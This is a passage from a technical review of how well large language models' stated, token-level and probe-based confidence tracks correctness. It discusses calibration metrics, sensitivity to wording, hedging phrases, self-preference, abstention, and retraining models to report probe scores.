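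The bins are the same as for ECE, and *ā* is the overall accuracy. Reliability is a calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution is higher when accuracy differs more between bins, which is what a user needs to tell good answers from bad ones. Uncertainty depends only on how hard the questions are.

In the earlier ECE example, 60 of the 100 answers had 90% confidence and were right 80% of the time, and the other 40 had 70% confidence and were right 65% of the time. Overall accuracy is 74%. Reliability is 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.007, resolution is 0.6 × 0.06² + 0.4 × 0.09² = 0.0054, and uncertainty is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924. The Brier score is therefore 0.007 − 0.0054 + 0.1924 = 0.194. Reporting 74% every time would have scored 0.1924, which is slightly better, because overconfidence adds more to the score than resolution subtracts.

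Ghosh and colleagues had all three kinds of signal for 842 questions, on which the models were right 28% of the time:

| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (five labels) | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.171 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement (ten answers) | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.147 |

Someone who looked only at ECE would choose stated confidence. Sampling agreement has twice the resolution, and this outweighs its worse calibration.

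The stated confidence in this table comes from the labels, not the 0 to 100 numbers, and the researchers recalibrated it separately for each model and question set. Recalibration explains the low ECE. It also gives every signal some resolution, even a constant report, which would become a low number on a hard set and a high one on an easy set. The advantage of sampling agreement may therefore be more than twofold within a single set.

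Only one of the five pre-registered hypotheses had even partial support. It concerned probes trained to predict, before the model had written anything, whether its sampled answers would disagree. These probes began to work about 7% of the way through the model's layers for factual questions and 28% for mathematics. However, in nine of eleven factual cases, a classifier that used only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at that point. The early signal may therefore reflect the type of question rather than a check of what the model remembers.

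### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues report results in *Calibration Is Not Enough* that seem to contradict the low correlations. They tested 11 models of up to 123 billion parameters on four sets of factual questions and found, using three measures of their own, that stated confidence hardly changed when they reworded the prompt.

Robustness is about the prompt. The researchers ask the same question with several wordings of the instructions, keep the cases in which the answer means the same, and take the standard deviation of the confidence scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

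$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{SD}_i$$

Stability and sensitivity are about the answer. The researchers keep the prompt fixed, draw ten answers at random and group them by meaning. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" or "It's Canberra" eight times and "Sydney" twice. Stability is 1 minus the standard deviation of confidence within the largest group, here the eight Canberras, averaged over questions. Sensitivity is the typical gap in confidence between a Canberra and a Sydney, minus the typical gap between two Canberras. Formally, it is the average over questions of

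$$\bigl|\,D(\text{largest group, smallest group}) - D(\text{largest group, largest group})\,\bigr|$$

where *D* is the mean absolute difference in confidence between members of the two groups.

A model that always reported a confidence of 95 would be perfectly robust and stable but have zero sensitivity. Verbalized confidence came close to this. On SciQ, a set of school science questions, it scored 0.99 for robustness, 1.00 for stability and 0.03 for sensitivity. Its average sensitivity over the four sets was 0.057, compared with 0.228 for the probability of "True".

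High sensitivity doesn't prove knowledge either, because the measure ignores which answer gets the higher confidence. When asked which lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model sometimes answered convex, which is wrong, and sometimes concave. It gave convex a confidence of 1 and concave a confidence of 0, and so got perfect scores for both stability and sensitivity. Random confidences of 0 and 1 scored 0.18 for sensitivity in a simulation by Xia and colleagues.

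The robustness of 0.99 comes from ten rewordings of the request for an answer, such as "Answer the question" and "Provide an answer for the question". Xia and colleagues separately tested seven versions of the confidence request. Some changed the scale, some replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and two had the model choose from 13 phrases running from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The average robustness scores given earlier, 0.913 for the confidence request and 0.986 for the answer request, correspond to typical spreads of 8.7 and 1.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

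A robustness of 0.913 is also less impressive than it looks. The lowest possible robustness is 0.5, since scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. A 123-billion-parameter Mistral model had this minimum robustness on one question. It correctly named titanium as the element with the symbol Ti for all ten answer requests, but reported a confidence of 1 after five and 0 after the other five.

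Some of the spread comes from converting phrases into numbers. The strongest phrase, "almost certain", counted as 0.95, so a completely certain model would get 1 when asked for a number but 0.95 when asked for a phrase. The wording with "certainty" asked for a number from 0 to 10, at least in the published version of the prompt, so it changed the scale as well as the word.

### How both results can be true

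Robustness measures how far the numbers move, while rank correlation measures whether they keep their order. When nearly all the reports are close together, small movements are enough to scramble the order. Suppose a model rates five answers under two requests:

| Answer | Request 1 | Request 2 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 93 | 1.5 |
| B | 95 | 96 | 0.5 |
| C | 94 | 94 | 0 |
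| D | 93 | 92 | 0.5 |
| E | 92 | 95 | 1.5 |

The average standard deviation is 0.8 points, so robustness is 0.992, which is higher than any four-set average Xia and colleagues found for verbalized confidence. The rank correlation is exactly zero. Someone who wants to check the answer with the lowest confidence would check E after the first request and D after the second.

Robustness can also fall while the order of the answers stays the same. If a new request lowered every reported confidence by 30 points, for example, robustness would be only 0.85. A user who sends the least confident tenth of answers to an expert would still send the same ones, but a user with a fixed threshold of 90 would have to reject almost everything. Robustness and rank correlation therefore matter to different users, and a study of wording should report both.

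Xia and colleagues correlated the reports from their seven confidence requests and found that larger models were more consistent. Reports stayed more consistent when the request changed the scale or a single word than when it switched to phrases, and models with up to 32 billion parameters had the most trouble when the phrases were lettered options. The near-zero correlations in the Qwen2.5 audit are therefore probably an extreme case, because the models were small, their reports were near the top of the scale, and the formats differed in much more than wording.

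### Phrases instead of numbers

People seldom ask a model for a number, and models often express doubt with phrases such as "probably" or "I'm fairly sure". Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, trained a small model on people's ratings of such phrases, so that it could convert a hedged sentence into a confidence score. They then compared phrases with numbers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong. These are the AUROCs for four models of the time:

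| Model | Phrases, plain question | Phrases, told to hedge if unsure | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.504 | 0.528 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.759 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.616 | 0.818 | 0.492 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.497 | 0.573 | 0.560 |

The best format depends on the model. GPT-5's confidence numbers separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but its phrases when told to hedge are close to chance. Claude Sonnet 4's numbers do no better than chance, but its phrases when told to hedge separate the answers very well. So a low AUROC in one format doesn't mean that a model lacks information about which answers are right. Some of the gain from telling models to hedge may come from refusals, which Tao and colleagues counted as zero confidence.

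Their method assumes that "probably" means the same thing from a model as from a person. A model could instead use the word in its own consistent way, which a user could learn. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models do this, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They scored each sentence in a reply by drawing further replies to the same question and counting how many did not contradict the sentence. They defined a phrase's meaning, for a given model and question set, as the average score of the sentences containing it.

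The phrases' meanings were fairly consistent within a question set. Liu and Cohan used a phrase's average to predict the scores of new sentences from the same set, with a typical error between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. The error was between 0.12 and 0.29 when they applied the average to a different set. It rose from 0.11 to 0.26 for GPT-5, but only from 0.11 to 0.13 for Qwen3-32B.

For many models, the dependable difference is between hedging and not hedging, so a user can't assume that "fairly sure" is a stronger claim than "I think". Most models seemed to keep their phrases in a similar order from one set to another, with rank correlations of about 0.7 to 0.9, when Liu and Cohan counted sentences with no hedge as a kind of phrase. When they left these sentences out, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it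 didn't change for the small Qwen3-1.7B.

The phrases' meanings also shifted with the difficulty of the questions. In eight of the 13 models, a phrase's average score correlated at 0.6 or more with the model's accuracy on the question set. Perhaps models tend to use "probably" for answers that are less reliable than usual for that kind of question. The word would then help readers compare answers within one subject, but it would mislead anyone who compared a "probably" about geography with one about law.

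The wording of the instructions also affected the phrases. Liu and Cohan gave four models a system prompt saying that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty. In all four, the average scores of different phrases moved closer together, so the phrases distinguished less between levels of confidence.

### Rewriting the rated answer

In all these experiments the model rates an answer it has just produced, but Kim and Kang chose the answer themselves. They filled in the guess in the prompt of Tian and colleagues and let the model write only the probability. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. As a check, they filled in the model's own answer again, and average confidence changed by at most 0.022 in any of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

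The table gives the difference in stated confidence between two answers to the same question, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Comparison | Pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in its standard form, minus another accepted form | 5,000 | +0.114 |
| The same, where the two forms really differ | 3,755 | +0.152 |
| Correct answer, minus another model's wrong answer | 12,540 | +0.056 |
| Model's own wrong answer, minus another model's wrong answer | 9,359 | +0.044 |
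| Correct answer, minus the model's own wrong answer | 9,359 | −0.008 |

The top two rows use TriviaQA, a quiz collection that lists several accepted forms of each answer. Writing a correct answer in its standard form raised confidence about twice as much as replacing a wrong answer with a correct one. The wording effect ranged from 0.030 for Llama 3 8B to 0.225 for Qwen3.5 9B.

The wording effect may not be purely an artifact, since a model that doesn't recognise an unusual name for something has some reason to doubt it. But the standard form matched the model's own correct answer in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the alternative, so familiarity could also explain the effect. On TriviaQA, the models rated the correct answer's standard form 0.074 above the wrong answer and its alternative form 0.019 below it.

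In the third row, the correct answer got more confidence than the wrong one in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%. Counting ties as half, that is an AUROC of 0.55, which is close to chance. Across different questions, the AUROC of the same models' confidence in their own answers averaged 0.70. Much of the information in a confidence number therefore seems to be about the question, and little about which of two plausible answers is right. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a score that depended only on the difficulty of each question, and ignored the answer, had an AUROC of 0.83.

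The 55% probably understates what these models can do in general, because the pairs cover only questions that another model had answered incorrectly. The models themselves answered 24% of these questions correctly. They could also recognise an absurd answer, giving an average confidence of only 0.183 when Kim and Kang substituted the correct answer to a different question.

The last two rows cover questions the model had got wrong. The model gave its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the right one, and more than it gave another model's wrong answer. The prompt didn't include the source of any answer, so this preference may simply mean that the model's original answer still seemed the most plausible to it.

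### Who seems to have written it

A chat model's prompt marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used these marks to change who appeared to have written an answer without changing its words. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU with one option already proposed, in either the model's turn or the user's, and asked how likely that option was to be correct. They did this for all four options, so most of the answers attributed to the model were ones it would not have chosen.

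| Form of confidence | Average rise when the answer is in the model's turn | Rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 0.158 | 0.098 |
| Stated percentage | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| One of seven phrases, "very low" to "very high" | 0.268 | 0.261 |

For stated percentages, the rise ranged from 0.015 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.354 in the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. The average of 0.181 is much larger than the preference of 0.044 that Kim and Kang found when nothing in the prompt identified the author, though the models and questions differed. Apparent authorship thus seems to add to the confidence that comes from the answer's content.

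Some of this could be a reasonable inference. Answers in a model's own turn are usually its best attempts, so appearing there is weak evidence that an answer is right. In this experiment it wasn't evidence, because the researchers had put every option there, one at a time.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it when asking for confidence. Calibration improved in their test, but three of every four rated options were wrong, so the right average confidence was 25% and anything that lowered the reports would have helped. For reports given as percentages or phrases, the change in ECE is almost equal to the change in average confidence, as it would be if every report simply dropped. The method may be worth using on an overconfident model, but these figures don't show that it makes right and wrong answers easier to tell apart.

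*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small group of internal components whose activity doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so part of the overconfidence seems to be a fixed tendency of the model. Adjusting only ten of these components improved calibration considerably, but stronger adjustments began to damage useful information about confidence. This tendency would help explain why models give a plausible wrong answer nearly as high a confidence number as a right one.

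### Token confidence is no neutral yardstick

Since stated confidence depends so much on wording, it is tempting to judge it against token confidence. But the prompt changes more than the level of token confidence. When Kim and Kang scored the same answers after different prompts, it also changed how well token confidence separated right answers from wrong ones:

| Text before the answer | AUROC of token confidence |
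|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.568 |
| Question with an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 |
| Full request for a guess and its probability | 0.757 |

The stated numbers had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout. They look clearly better than token confidence if the researcher computes token confidence after the bare question, and somewhat worse if the researcher uses the prompt that produced the answer. Which measure did better depended on the prompt in 13 of the 20 combinations, and in eight of these the difference was too large to be noise with either prompt. The shift was just as large in four bigger models, of up to 72 billion parameters.

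Most of the improvement came from the instruction to be brief, and the request for a probability had little effect on the ranking. This is probably because a chat model normally answers a bare question in a full sentence. The probability of a one-word reply then depends largely on how unusual such a short reply is, which has little to do with whether the word is right. In a multiple-choice test, where the prompts already asked for a single letter, the choice of prompt mattered much less for most of the models.

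This helps explain why studies reach different conclusions about which kind of confidence is better, since researchers compute token confidence after different prompts and some don't report which. Kim and Kang recommend computing it after the prompt that produced the answer if it will be used to decide whether to give that answer. Any conversion from token confidence to the chance of being right also has to be fitted under the prompt it will be used with. When Kim and Kang fitted a conversion under one prompt and used it under another, the Brier score, which started at about 0.17 to 0.20, rose by between 0.05 and 0.15.

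## What the numbers say about being right

A confidence number can shift with the wording of the request and still separate right answers from wrong ones. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found both effects in the same experiment. They gave 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, and each model returned a short answer together with its confidence. They then asked for the model's confidence in that answer again in a separate call, and also counted how many of three further answers matched the original. The table gives the AUROC of each signal:

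| Signal | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Confidence stated in a separate call | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

Stated confidence did much better than sampling agreement, the reverse of what Matta and colleagues found with a Qwen model. Sampling agreement did worse partly because three extra answers allow only four different scores. The models also repeated their mistakes. All three extra answers agreed with the original on four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

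To test the effect of wording, Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence in two other ways. One request was a paraphrase with a scale from 0 to 100, and the other asked for the probability of being wrong, which they subtracted from one. The new numbers differed from those of the separate call by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. Some of Sonnet's changes may be ordinary inconsistency, because it ran with its default randomness and the researchers didn't repeat the same request for comparison. But the AUROCs they report for the reworded requests are all above 0.9, so the rewording left most of the ranking intact.

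These results are based on nine errors by one model and eight by the other. If DeepSeek had made one more error and given it a higher confidence than every right answer, its AUROC would have fallen from 0.956 to about 0.86.

The number of errors depends on an audit. Automatic marking had counted four of DeepSeek's right answers and three of Sonnet's as wrong, for example because a model wrote "Hazell" instead of "James Hazell". A right answer marked wrong looks like a confident mistake. Meyer and colleagues corrected these answers and dropped a disputed question about the origin of French fries, which left 99 questions. They audited only the answers marked wrong, so the audit could raise the measured accuracy but not lower it.

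### Questions with a known probability

One way around the shortage of errors is to ask questions for which the exact chance of being right is known. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, did this in a preregistered study of 11 models. They told the model a person's sex and an age the person had reached, and asked it to guess the age at death. The model also had to state the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For any guess *k* and margin *r*, American life tables give the real probability:

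$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i$$

Here *S_i* is the chance that the person survives to age *i*, given their current age, and *q_i* is the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age. The researchers could therefore compare each stated probability with a true probability, while other studies can only compare it with whether an answer was right or wrong.

Stated confidence correlated with the true probabilities at 0.94 on average for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. The table shows two models from each group. Its last column shows how much overconfidence rises for each point a question gets harder. This value is 0 if confidence falls as fast as the chance of being right and about 1 if confidence doesn't change with difficulty.

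| Model | Average confidence | Average true probability | Multiples of five | Rise in overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 53.4% | 53.8% | 18% | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (reasoning) | 53.1% | 54.5% | 90% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 100% | 1.00 |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 mostly gave round numbers and was still well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.040. Rounding to the nearest five moves a number by at most 2.5 points, which matters little if the numbers are spread over the whole scale but more in the studies where nearly all of them fall between 80 and 100.

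Even so, the models as a group didn't adjust their confidence enough. When the margin allowed for a guess grew from one year to 20, the true probability of being right rose 82 points, from 9.6% to 92.0%, while their average confidence rose 46 points, from 34.2% to 80.5%. People show the same pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Across all six of the study's question sets, the models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time.

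The lifespan questions favour the models in one respect, because each question includes the margin that makes it hard or easy. A model needs to know how much lifespans vary but doesn't need to judge whether it remembers a fact correctly. Michael and colleagues also tested models from 2024 and 2025, and the reasoning models differed from the others in more than their use of reasoning.

### Tests of newer models

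*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen somewhat newer models three times each on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing blindly and always reporting 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

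A model that gets many answers right can beat the blind guesser even if its confidence numbers don't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, so a fairer comparison is with reporting the same confidence every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time. If it had reported 82.7% after every answer, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143. Its actual score of 0.103 is clearly better, so its numbers did carry information about its answers. Some of that information may only concern the type of question, because a model can identify questions it has no way to answer, such as the colour of a kiosk.

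More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort.

Results from other 2026 tests vary widely by task. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.919 for GPT-5 on 108 medical questions and 0.644 for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. GPT-5 made only six errors, and GPT-5.5 has no AUROC because it made none. On mathematics, *When Words Fall Short* (2026) found AUROCs of only 0.638 for GPT-5 mini, 0.584 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.686 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The highest figures, including those of Meyer and colleagues, come from tests in which the models made very few errors.

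*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports a larger medical test, in which GPT-6 Luna Decisions had an AUROC of 0.895 on 1,271 questions. This figure is based on the probabilities the model assigned to the options, not on a confidence number it wrote.

Confident errors are still common among the latest models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models from six laboratories while they answered questions as agents. GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5's confidence was much closer to its accuracy. Overall, the models stated more than 80% confidence in 120 of 167 wrong answers, so a user who sent only answers below 80% to an expert would have missed most of the errors.

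On at least one task, some models were slightly more confident when they were wrong. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify an author's age from the writing. The correlation between confidence and being right was +0.12 for Claude Fable 5, about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Average confidence ranged from 62% to 88% depending on the model, so a confidence number was a better guide to which model had given it than to whether the answer was correct. Perhaps each model has a usual level of confidence that it reports when it has little else to go on.

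### Confidence and the decision to answer

If a confidence number only partly tracks correctness, it may also reflect something else, such as how likely the model is to stand by its answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied how confidence relates to a model's choice between answering and abstaining.

In their main experiments, the researchers gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The model first had to choose an answer, and they recorded its token confidence, rescaled to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for declining to answer, which GPT-4o chose 56.6% of the time. First-round confidence predicted which questions it would decline, and an increase of 0.1 lowered the chance of declining by about 12 percentage points.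 Once the analysis included confidence, question difficulty added almost nothing to the prediction.

They also asked each model, in a separate call, to rate its first answer on a list of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In all four models, stated confidence and token confidence each improved the prediction of abstention beyond what the other could do alone. The two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence was worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it mainly added information about the model's behaviour.

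To find out whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations while it runs. The pattern was Gemma 3 27B's average activations on 25 high-confidence questions minus its average activations on 25 low-confidence ones. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

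The size of this swing doesn't prove that the pattern represents the model's assessment of its chances of being right. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and that of the abstention option. The pattern was therefore built partly from the model's inclination to abstain, so we would expect it to affect abstention.

A similar problem affects the estimate that 67% of the effect came from a shift in confidence and 26% from a change in how the model used its confidence. The measure of the shift includes the probability of the abstention option. A model that always picks the most probable option abstains exactly when abstention is the most probable, so the measure is close to being the outcome itself. The experiment also used only token confidence, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of the confidence number a model states.

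In a further test, they told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a threshold *T*, and varied *T* from 0 to 100. If *c* is the model's token confidence as a percentage, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was roughly

$$T_{50} \approx 1.8\,c - 98$$

A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a *T₅₀* equal to *c*. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o's *T₅₀* was about 46, so it often declined to answer when its confidence was well above the threshold it was given. Writing a threshold into a prompt can therefore give quite different results from applying the same threshold afterwards to recorded confidence scores.

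### A number that predicts the decision better than the truth

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Dharshan Kumaran, the first author of the abstention study, asked whether a model's stated confidence mainly reflects whether its answer is correct or whether it decides to commit to that answer. In the first stage of the experiment, the model answers a question and then rates its confidence in a separate call, with no mention of abstaining. In the second, it sees the question and its answer again, but not its rating, and chooses between showing the answer to a user and replying "I don't know".

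Each confidence signal from the first stage can then predict two things about the same answers, namely whether they are right and whether the model later commits to them. Kumaran computes an AUROC for each and takes the difference, called the decision–truth gap:

$$\Delta_{DT} = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

A positive gap means that the signal predicts the model's decision better than it predicts correctness. The table gives the results for four models that answered without reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B), each on two sets of questions:

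| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Decision–truth gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ten labels | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Token confidence | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

The median for the 0 to 100 scale leaves out Gemma 4 on one set of questions, where more than 98% of its reports were exactly 100.

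Four reasoning models showed the same pattern on four sets of questions. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. These models had their own written reasoning in context in both stages, so a remark such as "I'm not sure" could have influenced both the rating and the decision. Token confidence was also a weaker alternative in these models. Stated confidence was the better guide to correctness in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compute both, probably because a reasoning model has usually chosen its answer before it writes the final token.

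The abstention prompt included a warning that the models should be very careful and that it was better to be safe than sorry. When Kumaran removed the warning, the models abstained less often, but the gap for stated confidence remained.

### Could abstention be a threshold on confidence?

A positive gap has a less interesting explanation. Suppose that stated confidence measures only the chance of being right, and that the model abstains whenever this number falls below a threshold. The number would then predict abstention very well, because it determines abstention. It would predict correctness less well, because some answers with low confidence turn out to be right. For example, imagine a model whose confidence is perfectly calibrated and which withholds every answer rated below 80:

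| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50 | 45 | 5 | Commit |
| 60 | 50 | 30 | 20 | Abstain |

The AUROC for abstention is 1, because every answer the model withholds has a lower confidence number than every answer it gives. The AUROC for correctness is 0.70. This gap of 0.30 is larger than any in the table of Kumaran's results, even though this model's confidence number, by construction, reflects only its chance of being right.

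Kumaran tries to rule out this explanation by removing from stated confidence everything that token confidence can account for. Within each model and question set, a straight line predicts stated confidence from token confidence, and the difference between the actual and predicted values is the residual. If the line predicts 85 for an answer and the model states 75, the residual is −10. The question is whether answers with low residuals are more likely to be wrong, more likely to be withheld, or neither. Kumaran also does the reverse, removing stated confidence from token confidence. These are the median AUROCs over the eight combinations:

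| Signal | Correctness | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, with token confidence removed | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token confidence, with stated confidence removed | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The residual of stated confidence predicts the model's decision but is no better than chance at predicting correctness. In several combinations, answers with lower residuals were more likely to be right. The residual of token confidence still predicts both. Kumaran argues that stated confidence must also include a readiness to commit that is separate from the evidence, because if it were just a noisy measure of the evidence, its residual would be pure noise and would predict neither outcome.

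The argument works only if the noise enters when the model reports its number and doesn't affect the later decision to answer or abstain. Suppose instead that the model makes one imperfect assessment of each answer and uses it for both the number and the decision. An answer it underrates would get a low number and be withheld. Errors in the assessment would then predict abstention but not correctness, as in the table. With these statistics, a persistent error in self-assessment is hard to distinguish from a separate readiness to commit.

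Some of the overlap may also have a simpler cause. The confidence request and the abstention request both show the model its "previous answer", while token confidence comes from the answering step itself. How a model responds to being shown its own answer could affect both its confidence rating and its decision whether to abstain.

On any of these readings, part of the stated number predicts the model's choice between A and B in a separate call that contains no confidence number. It could not do this if it came only from the scale or a tendency toward round numbers. Yet it doesn't help a user find the wrong answers. Researchers could therefore remove every effect of order, scale and wording and be left with a perfectly stable number that mostly predicts what the model will do next, not whether its answer is correct.

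### Commitment inside the model

Kumaran looked for the same division in Gemma 4's internal activations just after its answer, before any mention of abstaining. A probe trained to predict whether the model would later abstain reached an AUROC of 0.94, while one trained to predict correctness reached 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had seen the options, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. Most of the information about the decision therefore appears after the model has read the options and answered. The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns of activity, so the model seems to represent its commitment to an answer largely separately from information about whether the answer is correct.

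A steering experiment tested whether activity related to stated confidence affects the decision to abstain. Kumaran subtracted Gemma 4's average activations on 100 answers with low stated confidence from those on 100 answers with high stated confidence. Kumaran then removed the part of this difference that also appeared in the equivalent difference for token confidence, to isolate what was specific to stated confidence. Steering the model towards low stated confidence increased abstention. Steering it towards high stated confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering.

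This fills a gap in the earlier steering experiment, which used only token confidence. But it covers one model and 200 test questions, and the part of the token-confidence pattern not shared with stated confidence also changed abstention. In Gemma 3 the two patterns were too similar to separate. The reported number and the decision probably both depend on the same internal state, so the result doesn't mean that the number causes the decision.

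### Information the report leaves out

If the number a model states is a poor measure of correctness, the model may still hold a better one internally. The clearest evidence comes from Xi and colleagues, whose experiment with shuffled options was part of this work. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, on four sets of 1,000 factual questions, with ten replies to each question. Their hidden-state probe read the model's activations after it had finished reasoning and just before it gave its answer. They trained the probe on TriviaQA questions only, using the correctness of the model's replies. These are the results for Qwen:

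| Questions | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Across both models, the probe's ECE was between 5 and 38 times lower than that of stated confidence. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the probe learned from 10,000 questions with marked answers while the stated numbers had no such correction. When Xi and colleagues used marked TriviaQA answers to relabel Qwen's stated numbers, their ECE on TriviaQA fell to 0.013, as good as the probe's. But on the other three sets, the same relabelling left an average ECE of 0.274, compared with 0.056 for the probe. Relabelling also can't improve the ranking of answers, which the probe did better. On EntityQuestions, for example, its AUROC was 0.913, against 0.812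 for stated confidence. Qwen's activations therefore contained information that its stated numbers lacked.

Most of this information is about the question rather than the particular answer. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe ranked the right ones higher only 65% of the time for Qwen and 64% for Ministral, which was no better than counting how often each answer appeared. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as choosing the most common one. Kim and Kang similarly found that stated confidence differs more between questions than between two plausible answers to one question. A model's confidence can apparently reflect whether it is likely to be right about a topic without reflecting which of its guesses is right.

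A user with only text access can't run a probe, so Xi and colleagues retrained the models to report the probe's scores, as in the experiment with shuffled options. They sampled 20 replies to each training question and discarded those whose wording no longer fitted the new number, such as one that called an answer definitely true and then gave it 35. They then trained the base version, the model before chat and reasoning training, on 10,000 of the rest. The table gives Qwen's averages on the three sets of questions that it had not trained on:

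| Version of Qwen | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Retrained on its own confidence numbers | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Retrained on its success rate for each question | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Retrained on the probe's score for each reply | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Retrained on the average probe score for each question | 0.099 | 0.785 |
| ConfTuner | 0.125 | 0.815 |

The improvement came from the new numbers, since the same training with the old numbers changed very little (second row). Accuracy was 28% in both cases, so the two versions had about the same knowledge and differed in the confidence they reported. Averaging the probe's scores over all replies to a question worked slightly better than scoring each reply separately, as expected if the probe mostly detects which questions the model can answer.

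Success rates were a more accurate measure than the probe's scores of how often the model got each training question right, but training on them gave worse results. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model can learn to reproduce the probe's scores because they come from its own activations, but can only memorise the part of the variation in success rates that its activations don't reflect. ConfTuner, which trains directly on whether answers are right instead of on probe scores, ranked answers best.

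Retraining Qwen on the probe's scores also made its confidence numbers more consistent with each other. If a model gives several incompatible answers to one question, its confidence in them should add up to no more than 100%. On TriviaQA, the total exceeded 200% on a third of the questions before retraining and on 13% afterward.

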